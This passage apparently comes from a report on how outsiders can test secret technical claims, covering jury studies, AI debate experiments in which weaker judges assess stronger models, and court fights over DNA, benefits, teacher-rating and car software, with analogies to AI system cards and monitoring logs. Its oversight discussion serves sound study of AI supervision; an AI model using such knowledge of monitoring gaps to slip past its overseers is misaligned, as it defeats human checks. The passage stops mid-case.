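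Other studies show that questioning can easily damage an expert's credibility regardless of merit. In a 1990 experiment that Austin reviews, a lawyer asked an expert a question that attacked her credibility. Mock jurors rated her as less credible whether she admitted the accusation, denied it or did not answer because the lawyer withdrew the question. In a trial simulation reported in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019), jurors at a county courthouse found a forensic dentist less credible after a lawyer questioned him about the subjectivity of his method and his exposure to potentially biasing information. That reaction may be reasonable for a subjective method, but a drop in credibility alone does not show that jurors can tell a sound expert from an unsound one.

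Calling a second expert has had much the same effect. In a 2008 experiment by Levett and Kovera, mock jurors moved towards the opposing expert's position whether or not the first expert's research was valid. In a 2009 follow-up, an opposing expert who explained the science helped jurors notice a missing control group, but their verdicts did not change. Kovera attributes jurors' general scepticism to their assuming that both experts are hired guns and that scientists have not reached a consensus.

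This could help whichever side benefits from doubt. In a 1995 experiment on eyewitness evidence, also reviewed by Austin, one expert made mock jurors more sensitive to how well the witness could have seen the crime. When an opposing expert criticised the research, the jurors became more sceptical of the witness but less sensitive to the viewing conditions. A developer facing a well-supported challenge might need only an expert who makes the science look unsettled, but the same confusion would hurt the developer if it had the burden of proof.

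Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, who spent far less time on the evidence than a court would. A specialist panel could be better at spotting a flawed AI evaluation, but the results for judges and attorneys suggest that legal experience alone would not be enough.

### AI models that argue before a less informed judge

AI researchers have studied the similar problem of how a person can judge the answers of a system that knows more than she does. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a less informed judge picks one. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a version that combines debate with tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. Debate experiments test debate as a way to supervise AI, but they also measure how much a judge gains from hearing a second informed party.

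Early results were poor. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by counter-arguments. Readers did about as well without the arguments and counter-arguments.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) had more success, using human debaters. The judges had not read the passage and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single expert, who argued for the correct answer in half the cases. Researchers call the single-expert arrangement consultancy. It is close to the situation of someone reading a system card, where one informed party speaks and nobody can use the records to contradict it.

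Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges who could not see the passage answered 60% of questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the passage, and a tool showed the judge which quotations were genuine. A debater could still quote selectively, but its opponent could respond with another quotation from the passage.

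*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended tests of debate to subjects such as mathematics and coding, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information but was less capable, the results of that second comparison were mixed. This suggests that debate would be more useful for revealing what is in a developer's test logs than for settling whether a difficult evaluation was sound.

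Later work moved beyond reading passages. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about subjects such as COVID-19. Debate between two AI advisers improved participants' accuracy more than advice from a single one did, and the gain was larger for people who already held mainstream views than for sceptics.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy. Nobody has a verified answer to check against when judging whether a model could help develop a new biological weapon. The reading experiments also gave both debaters the complete passage, so neither could withhold any of it from the other. A court order for test records would not fully recreate those conditions, because the developer's own staff would usually search for the records.

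## Criminal cases: defendants who asked to see the software

For about two decades, criminal defendants in the United States have asked judges to let them examine the secret software used to produce evidence against them. Judges have mostly refused. The clearest count is for TrueAllele, a program that the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics developed to interpret mixtures of DNA. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the two sides fought over its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. The exceptions were *Pickett* in New Jersey, *Ellis* in a federal court in Pennsylvania and *Watson* in Virginia.

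The legal test for admitting scientific evidence made little difference. Some states follow *Frye*, under which the judge asks whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept a method. Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert*, under which the judge also considers whether anyone has tested the method and how often it errs. Nebraska's supreme court applied *Daubert* in *State v. Simmer* and declined to require independent testing of the code, even though a standard that considers testing might seem to help a defendant who wants to run his own tests.

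The disputes over TrueAllele are similar to those over closed AI models, although TrueAllele is not the kind of AI model that comes with a system card. A company says its product works, cites studies written mostly by its own staff, and keeps secret what an outsider would need to check those studies.

### What DNA-mixture software computes

A person has two variants, one from each parent, at each of the places on the genome that forensic laboratories examine. If a sample comes from one person and contains plenty of DNA, an analyst can compare its variants with the suspect's. But a swab from a gun may hold DNA from several people. Their variants overlap, some fail to register ("drop-out"), and stray fragments from contamination appear ("drop-in"). Analysts often cannot tell how many people contributed.

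TrueAllele and its competitors deal with this by calculating a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same data if an unrelated person contributed instead

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The ratio is not the probability that he is guilty, or even that he touched the gun, because those probabilities also depend on the other evidence.

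The answer depends on assumptions in the code. Suppose a sample from one person shows only variant A at some location, and A makes up 10% of the copies in the population. The suspect has A and B, so he can be the source only if B dropped out. If the program assumes that each copy drops out 20% of the time, the chance of seeing only A is 16% if he is the source and about 3.8% if an unrelated person is. The ratio is about 4.2, which counts against him. If the program assumes a drop-out rate of 1%, the chances are about 1.0% and 1.2% respectively, and the ratio of 0.84 slightly favours him. Real programs have dozens or hundreds of such parameters and combine the results from many locations, so small differences can grow.

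Nobody can check the ratio a program reports against a known correct value. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division contrasted this with a breathalyser, whose reading an examiner can compare with a blood sample. Researchers can test a program on mixtures they prepared themselves, which shows whether it points to the wrong people, but not whether a ratio of a trillion should have been a million. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) mentions a 2016 case in which two leading programs reached different conclusions about the same sample.

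### Chubbs: published methods are enough

California prosecutors used TrueAllele, Cybergenetics' DNA analysis software, against Martell Chubbs, whom they had charged with a 1977 murder. The trial judge ordered disclosure of the source code and excluded the DNA evidence when Cybergenetics would not hand over the code. In 2015 an appeals court sided with the prosecution.

The defence expert had submitted a declaration explaining why she needed the code. According to Cen and colleagues, the court reasoned that the declaration showed she already understood TrueAllele's method, which patents and published articles also described, and that this weakened her claim to need anything more. The court also thought that the existing testimony and peer-reviewed studies gave the defence enough to assess the program's reliability. Most of that evidence came from Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics,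 had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution.

Cen and colleagues object that a published method describes a class of possible programs. Two teams following the same article can choose different thresholds or discard different data, and the error may lie in those choices.

A request can also fail because the defendant knows too little about the software. In 2020 a New Jersey appeals court set aside an order to disclose the algorithms behind a ballistics imaging device because nothing concrete in the record supported the request. A defense expert may therefore have to identify what could be wrong inside a program without appearing to know so much that a judge considers inspection unnecessary.

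### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

The defence in *Pickett* overcame this problem with the help of a different program. New York City's medical examiner had built its own DNA-mixture software, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). According to Abebe and colleagues, it was used in more than 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017. The office had run several validation studies and resisted requests for the code.

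In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city to give FST's source code to a defence team under a protective order. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, found that the program dropped a location's data from its calculation, without notifying the user, when a sum of variant frequencies exceeded 0.97. Neither the publications about FST nor its validation materials mentioned this. Programmers may have added the step after a validation study, in which case the study tested a different version of the program from the one the city used in court.

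The computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews later told the New Jersey court that the hidden step tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) recounts that the judge eventually lifted the protective order, which let anyone read the code. The medical examiner's office announced that it would stop using FST. In *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* (2022), the New Jersey Appellate Division held that scientists did not generally accept FST and reversed a conviction.

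Even honest, competent validation studies could have missed the problem, because they measured how a program performed on chosen samples. Adams could compare what the code did with what the city said it did. An AI developer's description of a safeguard may become inaccurate in the same way if engineers change the safeguard after the tests and nobody updates the description.

### Pickett: what the New Jersey court ordered

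Police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett in April 2017 after two men fired into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Analysts using conventional methods linked his DNA to a ski mask but could not interpret the swabs from the guns. The program TrueAllele identified him as a source of DNA on a revolver. No New Jersey court had yet ruled on the program, so the prosecution asked for an admissibility hearing, where Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, the records of bugs and changes, and the data behind the validation studies.

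The state relied on 36 validation studies and a long list of favourable rulings elsewhere. The appeals court noted that only seven of the studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and that Perlin was an author of six and was acknowledged for his guidance in the seventh. None examined whether the code correctly carried out the method. Upturn, a civil rights group that filed a brief, added that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than the version in any of the studies.

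The rulings had a similar weakness. A Pennsylvania court had accepted TrueAllele in 2012 based on two studies that Perlin co-wrote, and later courts cited that decision without looking further. The New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards". By their count, 18 courts had refused independent review of the code, but those refusals rested largely on Perlin's testimony and papers.

Cybergenetics had been willing to let a defence expert inspect the code on an isolated computer, at a time and place the company chose, with a company representative watching and a camera recording. The expert could take notes only by hand and had to give them to the company when he left. A breach would trigger an automatic payment of $1 million. After negotiation, the state offered to host the inspection at the prosecutor's office and let the expert keep his notes. It still insisted on supervision, handwritten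 notes, the $1 million payment for a breach, and $3 million in liability insurance.

The best argument against these terms came from Perlin, who estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code. He was arguing that the code would be of little use to the defence. The judges concluded that a visual inspection with handwritten notes was not a meaningful review, and that an expert had to be able to run and test the program. They also noted that a model order for patent cases in northern California, where companies litigate over very valuable software, contains no automatic financial penalty.

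The court ordered disclosure under a protective order and left the details to the trial judge. Its ruling requires a defendant to first show a "particularized need". The trial judge weighs whether there is a rational basis for the request, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything unusual about the case. Pickett met the first requirement largely with Adams's 24-page declaration and the history of FST. Cen and colleagues point out that the FST code had become available only because an earlier court had compelled its disclosure, so that earlier request helped Pickett's succeed.

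The judges reasoned that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information and does not justify hiding it from a criminal defendant. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler had gone further in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), arguing that courts should not recognise a special trade secret privilege in criminal cases. A protective order can keep code away from competitors without withholding it from the accused, as a privilege would.

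### After the order

Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that within two weeks of the ruling, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information. They also took their objections to the state's supreme court. Meanwhile, the defence still had to argue about the form of access. According to The Markup, the teams in two TrueAllele cases learned that they would see the code on a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes. By March 2021 they had won an electronic copy that they could run.

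The federal case, *United States v. Ellis* (W.D. Pa. 2021), shows how much can go wrong after a defendant wins disclosure. The judge recorded that Cybergenetics was unwilling to disclose its source code, but she ordered disclosure that February. The order covered the code, everything the program depended on to run, and the records of errors and unexpected results from the main validation study. EFF, a digital rights group that had supported the defendant, welcomed the decision as the second of its kind that year.

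*Litigating DNA Software Panel* (Matthews, 2022) describes two computers given to the defence experts. One had a working copy of TrueAllele, but the experts could not inspect how it worked. The other had the source code, with some files missing, the folder structure removed and no instructions for assembling it. Its operating system was not one the company normally used to build the program. The experts never got the code to work, and could not confirm that it matched the working copy or follow the defendant's data through the calculation step by step.

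The prosecution replied that the experts could test individual functions and run public data through the working copy, and that letting them build the program would put the company's property at risk. Matthews answers that the experts could already read the code, so building it would add no risk. She writes as a defence expert, but one of the prosecution's own experts agreed that he could not have identified which functions processed the defendant's data. A challenger who wins access to an AI developer's records could face the same difficulty if the order lists "monitoring logs" but omits the software needed to read them.

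Five years later, the federal appeals court that covers both New Jersey and Pennsylvania reached the opposite result in *United States v. Anderson* (Bove, 2026). TrueAllele had given a ratio of 11.5 trillion for DNA on a gun found in a bag, after the state laboratory could not say whether there was a match. National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026) summarises the court's reasons for admitting the result. Five unaffiliated programs had produced similar ratios. TrueAllele had a false-positive rate of 0.005%, compared with 2% to 6% for human analysts, and the number of validation studies had grown to 42, eight of them peer-reviewed. The defendant wanted the source code so he could run his own tests, but the judges thought the existing independent testing was enough. They left any remaining flaws to be raised in cross-examination.

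The five other programs are better evidence than more studies by Perlin would have been, because unrelated teams are less likely to make the same mistake. They are evidence about the sample in this case, but they do not rule out an error that affects only some samples. Cybergenetics' *US v. Anderson* (2024) also says that the defence refused to test the copy of TrueAllele the company had provided. Refusing a limited offer may be reasonable when the expert thinks the test would reveal little, but it makes a request for more access harder to defend.

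### When the challenger's experts are wrong

The court in *Pickett* also relied on the history of STRmix, a competing program whose developers were not involved with FST. The judges wrote that independent analysts who reviewed STRmix's code found it had produced false results in 60 cases. Heimdahl and Matthews said that one error had affected 60 cases and required new ratios in 24. According to a newspaper report cited in the opinion, the ratios in the original and corrected statements appeared to be the same. The judges accepted that testing, not code review, had first revealed STRmix's errors.

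STRmix (2021) complained within two weeks that several of the briefs had misdescribed its software. The dispute returned in Paul Caneiro's murder case, where Heimdahl and Adams testified for the defence in December 2024. In the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office's *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), prosecutors argued that cross-examination had shown that Heimdahl mischaracterised STRmix both in that case and in *Pickett*. A STRmix developer had testified that, as far as he knew, none of the program's 15 known coding errors had ever produced a large false match. In the Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025), the judge refused to exclude the evidence.

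The prosecutors' brief argues for one side, and the refusal does not prove every accusation in it. But in *Pickett*, the prosecution had never asked the defence's expert to testify, so the judges relied largely on written submissions for the history of STRmix. A procedure for testing safety claims would need to let the developer question the challenger's experts too. FST is the better example of what reading the code can add, because its undisclosed step was in the code itself.

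### A breathalyser and a sentencing score

New Jersey judges had ordered disclosure of source code before. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's supreme court required Draeger, the manufacturer of a breathalyser called the Alcotest 7110, to open its code to independent review. Reviewers found errors, including two that affected how prosecutors had used the results. The court still accepted the device's readings, subject to corrections and conditions. Review can therefore lead to a claim being corrected instead of rejected, which may make developers less afraid of it.

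Eric Loomis had less success in Wisconsin. The judge who sentenced him considered his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled that using the score did not violate due process, because he could see the score, check the information about himself that went into it, and point to studies of the program's accuracy.

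The judges did have doubts about COMPAS, and required future reports that used its scores to include warnings that the method is proprietary, that the scores are based on data about groups, and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population. Loomis could read those warnings but still couldn't find out whether the problems affected his own score. Cen and colleagues regard this as the decision's main weakness. Outsiders are in much the same position when they read in a system card that a developer is uncertain about a safety test.

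### Can a defendant confront a machine?

Since 2004 the US Supreme Court has applied the Sixth Amendment's confrontation right to testimonial statements, roughly those made to establish facts for a prosecution. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors had used signed laboratory certificates to prove that a substance was cocaine. The Court held that the analysts were witnesses whom the defendant was entitled to question. It made no exception for neutral scientific documents, because an analyst may be careless or dishonest.

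When software produces the evidence, it is hard to say who the witness is. Several federal appeals courts have held that a machine's raw output is not a statement by any person, so the defendant has no witness to confront. In *People v. Wakefield* (2019), however, a New York appeals court held that TrueAllele's report was testimonial and that Perlin, the software's developer, had made the statement in it. Because Perlin had testified, the defendant had already confronted him. New York's highest court upheld the conviction in 2022.

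That answer lets the defendant question Perlin but doesn't provide any documents to base the questions on. Perlin could repeat that the program works, and a lawyer without the code would have little to contradict him with. The answer also depends on a program having one principal author. Hundreds of people may work on a frontier model, and its weights are produced by training rather than written by any of them.

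In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an analyst who had tested suspected drugs no longer worked for the laboratory, so a colleague testified in her place and based his opinion on her notes. The Supreme Court held that when an expert relays an absent analyst's statements to support his opinion, and they support it only if they are true, the statements are being used as evidence for their truth. If they are also testimonial, the defendant must have a chance to question the analyst. An expert who reports a program's result is in a similar position, but the case involved a human analyst, and the Court did not extend the rule to software.

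The legal scholar Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts were trying to fit machines into rules designed for people. She reasoned that when a jury has to trust a program's output, hidden errors can mislead it much as a witness can, but putting the program under oath would accomplish nothing. She instead proposed safeguards suited to machines, such as testing before trial, access to a program's earlier outputs and, in some cases, testimony from its programmers.

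So far, the confrontation right has done little to get defendants access to software. *Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation and ACLU of Pennsylvania as Amici Curiae* (2020) invoked it in *Ellis* alongside due process. The *Pickett* court relied on fairness, the right to present a defence and New Jersey's generous discovery rules, and said it did not need to decide the confrontation question. The grounds in *Pickett* are probably a more useful model for a right to challenge safety claims, because they concern what a person needs to test evidence, whoever or whatever produced it.

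Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would address part of the problem. It would require judges to hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the same reliability standard as expert testimony, with an exemption for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule could take effect no earlier than December 2027.

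The rule would have changed little in the DNA cases described here, because the prosecution called an expert in each one and the existing standard already applied. It also would not give anyone a right to source code. Its drafters do suggest that a judge ask whether anyone has validated the program in circumstances similar to the case at hand. A group of computer scientists and lawyers has tried to make that question precise.

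### Tests the defence would choose

Abebe and colleagues, including Wexler, think both sides in the disputes over source code have overlooked the limits of code review and validation studies. Reading code can reveal a programming mistake, but it cannot show how often a program is wrong. Validation studies measure errors, but on samples their designers chose. A program might be right about all 950 two-person mixtures in a study and wrong about 10 of the 50 five-person mixtures. Its error rate would be 1% overall, but 20% for a defendant whose case involved a five-person mixture.

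Their proposal, robust adversarial testing, lets the defence choose the samples and the measure. In their notation, A is the program, Q is a type of test case and F is the set of types that the defence selects. A performance test, check(A, Q), returns either "pass" or "fail". The program passes overall only if

check(A, Q) = pass for every Q in F

so the worst result decides. If the crime-scene sample contained about 100 picograms of DNA from two people, F might include one group of two-person mixtures with similar amounts of DNA and another analysed on the same make of equipment. The defence would also set the error rate that counts as failure, with guidance from researchers in the field.

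Suitable data may be hard to find. The proposal relies on pooling samples from existing studies, and one public database holds several hundred mixtures. If it held 500, and a third matched the case on the number of contributors, a fifth of those also matched on the amount of DNA, and a quarter of those also matched on the proportions, only about eight would remain. Even 30 tests without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

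Under the proposal, a program fails if the group is too small for a confident estimate. This puts the burden on those who want to use the program, which is sensible when a person's liberty is at stake. However, a defence lawyer could make any program fail by narrowing the group with more features until no samples were left. Abebe and colleagues recognise this danger and rely partly on the rules of relevance to prevent it. A judge would still have to decide which features matter, probably after hearing conflicting expert testimony.

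The defence also needs a copy of the program that it can run many times. Matthews warns that preparing a public data set and automating hundreds or thousands of tests takes substantial engineering work. Public defenders rarely have engineers on staff. Matthews adds that experts accept such a wide range of ratios for a known sample that a program can hardly fail a test. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that institutional barriers may keep lawyers from using their method.

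The approach would suit some AI safety claims better than DNA software. A tester can easily generate thousands of new requests for a language model and can often recognise a harmful answer. A challenger who doubted a refusal rate could ask for results on requests made in a particular language or spread over a long conversation, without seeing the model's weights. The challenger would still need the developer's permission to test a version that is not publicly available.

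### How a case comes to be contested

Disputes over source code are rare. Cybergenetics has said that investigators used TrueAllele in more than 1,000 criminal cases, with expert testimony in over 100 trials. The 24 disputes that Cen and colleagues counted would be at most 2.4% of that total. Most American defendants plead guilty, and many of the others have stronger arguments than a possible bug. Pickett had a software expert, six supporting briefs and a public defender's office prepared to appeal before trial.

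Some disputes also end before a judge rules. A prosecutor who fears a disclosure order can drop the DNA evidence or offer a better plea deal, and the case is then not counted among the orders granted. The refusal rate of 21 in 24 may therefore overstate how often a well-supported request fails to help the defendant. Many of the courts that refused also relied on one another's decisions, so the 21 refusals are not independent judgments.

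*Appellate Decisions* (2026), compiled by TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, lists more than fifty rulings that admitted the software and nine appeals that all upheld its reliability. *Pickett* is not one of the nine, presumably because that court ruled on access and did not decide whether the software was reliable. Most of the judges who admitted TrueAllele did so before anyone outside the company had studied its code, so the number of rulings is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears.

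These cases also cannot provide an error rate for secret software. Reviewers found problems in FST and the Alcotest, but lawyers choose programs they already suspect, and reviews that find nothing attract little attention. FST alone shows that a program can pass its validation studies and still do something its makers never disclosed.

According to Cen and colleagues, each of the three successful requests relied on errors that outsiders had found in comparable software. Someone challenging an AI developer would likewise be more likely to persuade a judge by citing a documented failure in a similar model than by arguing generally that closed systems may hide mistakes.

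But she would lack the defendants' main source of leverage. Prosecutors needed a judge to admit the DNA result, and the judge could exclude it if the company kept the code secret, as the trial judge in *Chubbs* did. A developer that publishes a system card is not asking a court to admit anything, so it loses no evidence by refusing to explain the figures.

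## Civil cases: software said to be fair, safe or reliable

If a program has caused people to lose money, a job or a relative, or threatens to, they can sue whoever relied on it and use discovery to ask how it works, even if no one has offered its output in court. In each of the five disputes below, a public body or a company had vouched for its software, and people who blamed the software got to see at least some of the records behind that assurance.

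### Idaho's benefits formula

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for care that lets about 3,600 Idaho adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. In 2011 the state's health department cut many of their budgets, some by as much as 40% according to the lawsuit that National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* summarises. ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* recounts that when people asked why, the department called its formula a trade secret. They sued in 2012, and an early injunction made the department hand over the documents it had used to calculate the budgets.

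In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), federal judge Lynn Winmill explained how the formula worked. An assessor recorded each person's needs on a form, and the software added or subtracted a dollar amount for each answer. One woman's calculation started from a fixed sum of $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted for her other answers to reach her annual budget.

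Anyone could follow that arithmetic once the department released it, but the data behind the dollar amounts was weak. The department began with 3,512 people's records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds more had identity numbers that matched nobody, or impossible figures such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The department built the formula from the 733 records that remained, about a fifth of the original number. Winmill put the loss at 66%, which is right only if the count excludes the first 1,300. The department argued the sample was still large enough. Winmill thought so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found, and the department's analyst admitted that one region was substantially underrepresented.

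The plaintiffs also asked for records of accuracy and bias tests, but Cen and colleagues report that the department had never run any. The department did not know how many people were getting too little, although one of its managers estimated that about 15% might need more than the formula gave them. Before the department abolished human review of disputed budgets, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with inadequate budgets were more likely to ask for a review, so 62% isn't the formula's error rate, but it should have prompted someone to check the formula. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill replied that hundreds of people could still have too little.

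The lawsuit was one reason for the lack of testing. A manager testified that the department had intended to test the formula regularly, but had received legal advice to stop testing or improving it while the case went on. An AI developer that expected a lawsuit might get the same advice about its safety evaluations. In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the formula's unreliability violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the state takes something away. He ordered the department to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly.

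Winmill also had to deal with an outside publisher's secrecy claim. The assessors scored people with a copyrighted booklet, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department would not let anyone use the booklet at an appeal hearing because the publisher feared for its sales. He ordered the department to let people see and present the pages they needed, and suggested a protective order to limit copying.

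The parties settled later that year, but the dispute over secrecy arose again with the next piece of software. In September 2023, the ACLU of Idaho (2023), which represents the plaintiffs, announced that a federal judge had refused to let the state keep a different assessment tool secret. According to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023), the ruling left the state the option of finding a tool whose owner did not withhold the information. Court-ordered records about one version of an AI model could likewise be out of date before anyone has finished reading them.

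### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district said it could measure how much each teacher improved students' test results. It used EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's students with the statewide average and sorted teachers into five groups. The district decided to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in three successive school years between 20% and 25% of those teachers left. SAS kept the program's equations and code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. Several teachers and their union sued.

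During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert received part of the source code under a protective order. He still could not reproduce the scores, though he had far more access than any teacher. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains that each score depended on the data of every other teacher, so checking one required all the data. The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate one score alone, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district and everyone else's results might change. An expert who obtained the code of an AI developer's monitoring system, but not the logs it had processed, would likewise be unable to reproduce its results.

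The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. The controllers wanted their urine samples tested independently, but the samples no longer existed. An appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for the samples, even though the controllers had been able to cross-examine the laboratory's director. If a developer had retired the AI model in dispute, the system card would still describe the tests, but nobody could rerun them.

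Smith's ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. He let the teachers go to trial on their claim that they could not verify their scores, but he rejected their other claims, including that using EVAAS was irrational. The teachers' own expert had agreed that the scores were correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness means improving results on standardized tests. Under the ruling, the Constitution gave teachers a right to check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, but did not stop the district from using a crude measure.

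Smith wrote that if a public agency bases high-stakes decisions on algorithms too secret to allow due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. He did not overturn the district's policy himself. The district had stopped using EVAAS in 2016, and in an October 2017 settlement it agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

A similar rule for safety claims would let a developer keep its records secret, but would stop a government agency from relying on the claim when it buys or approves a model. The rule would be easier to enforce than a disclosure order, because the agency would only have to refuse to rely on the claim. It would have little effect on a private company that can release a model without approval, since due process binds only governments.

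### Two reviews of Toyota's throttle software

In the late 2000s thousands of drivers complained that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own. Toyota denied that its electronic throttle was responsible. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, asked NASA engineers to examine the throttle. They spent ten months on the investigation and examined more than 280,000 lines of software with three automated tools, according to *Unintended accelleration* (2011), a blog summary of the official announcement.

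When the results came out in February 2011, the US Department of Transportation announced that the agencies had found no electronic cause of dangerous unintended acceleration. NASA's own conclusion was more careful. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes the engineers as writing that they had not found the electronics to be a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported, but that the lack of proof did not mean it could not happen. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a car safety consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

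Lawsuits gave other engineers a chance to examine Toyota's source code. In *Bookout v. Toyota*, the plaintiffs sued over a 2007 crash in Oklahoma that injured the driver of a 2005 Camry and killed her passenger. Their software expert was Michael Barr. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe his team's access to the source code in a secure room in Maryland. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), guards made sure that nobody brought paper in or out, or wore a belt or a watch.

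The Camry's main processor ran 24 programs, or tasks, at once. Barr focused on one he called Task X, which read the accelerator pedal, set the throttle and ran most of the safety checks. He concluded that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop it. The throttle motor would then keep executing the last command, and the pedal would have no effect. A separate timer was supposed to restart the processor if a task failed, but it could not detect the failure of most tasks. In one vehicle test, a car set to 68 mph accelerated past 90 after Task X stopped, and no safety feature intervened for 30 seconds.

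A program can corrupt memory by overfilling the stack, the space it uses to keep track of unfinished work, so that data spills into neighbouring memory. NASA had worried about this, and Barr's account of why NASA did not pursue it is the most useful part of the comparison.

| | NASA's review | Barr's review |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Part of a ten-month investigation | About 18 months according to Barr, more than 20 according to Safety Research & Strategies |
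| Code for the separate chip that monitored the main processor | Not provided | Reviewed |
| Share of the stack in use | 41%, a figure supplied by Toyota | 94%, by Barr's calculation |
| Hardware protection against corrupted memory | Told that the main processor had it | Found none |
| Breaches of an industry coding standard | More than 7,000, checking some of the rules | More than 80,000, checking all of them |
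| Conclusion | No evidence that electronics had caused large unintended accelerations | Software defects could cause them, and probably caused this crash |

The comparison suggests that a neutral expert who depends on the company for basic facts can ask the right question and still get the wrong answer. It does not show that an adversarial expert is better than a neutral one. The right-hand column and the account of what NASA was told come from Barr, whom the plaintiffs hired. Barr could also build on NASA's work, and he had time for things NASA did not, such as examining the operating system and running parts of the software in a simulator, according to his comments reproduced in Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013).

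A company can give a wrong figure without lying. Barr attributed the stack figure to mistakes in Toyota's analysis, which had ignored about 350 functions. If an outside evaluator asks an AI developer what share of a model's activity it monitors, the developer's honest answer could be just as wrong, and the evaluator would need the logs to find out.

Barr could not prove what had happened in the crash, because the software kept no record of this kind of failure and restarting the car made the problem disappear. He inferred the cause from witness accounts, the car's stopping distance, and the absence of a trapped pedal or a mechanical fault. He acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty. In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jurors decided on punitive damages.

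The public has seen only part of Barr's evidence. Middleboro Review's *What Toyota did* (2013), reposted from the trade publication EE Times, says a few lawyers held his full 800-page report and a redacted version was on file in a related federal case. Reporters had to use the trial transcript to reconstruct much of what the jury heard.

### Tesla's missing crash data

In April 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his phone while his Tesla Model S was running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company blamed the driver, who had overridden the car's speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had sold a defective system and that its marketing encouraged drivers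 to trust it too much. A California regulator also took the marketing complaint to a hearing.

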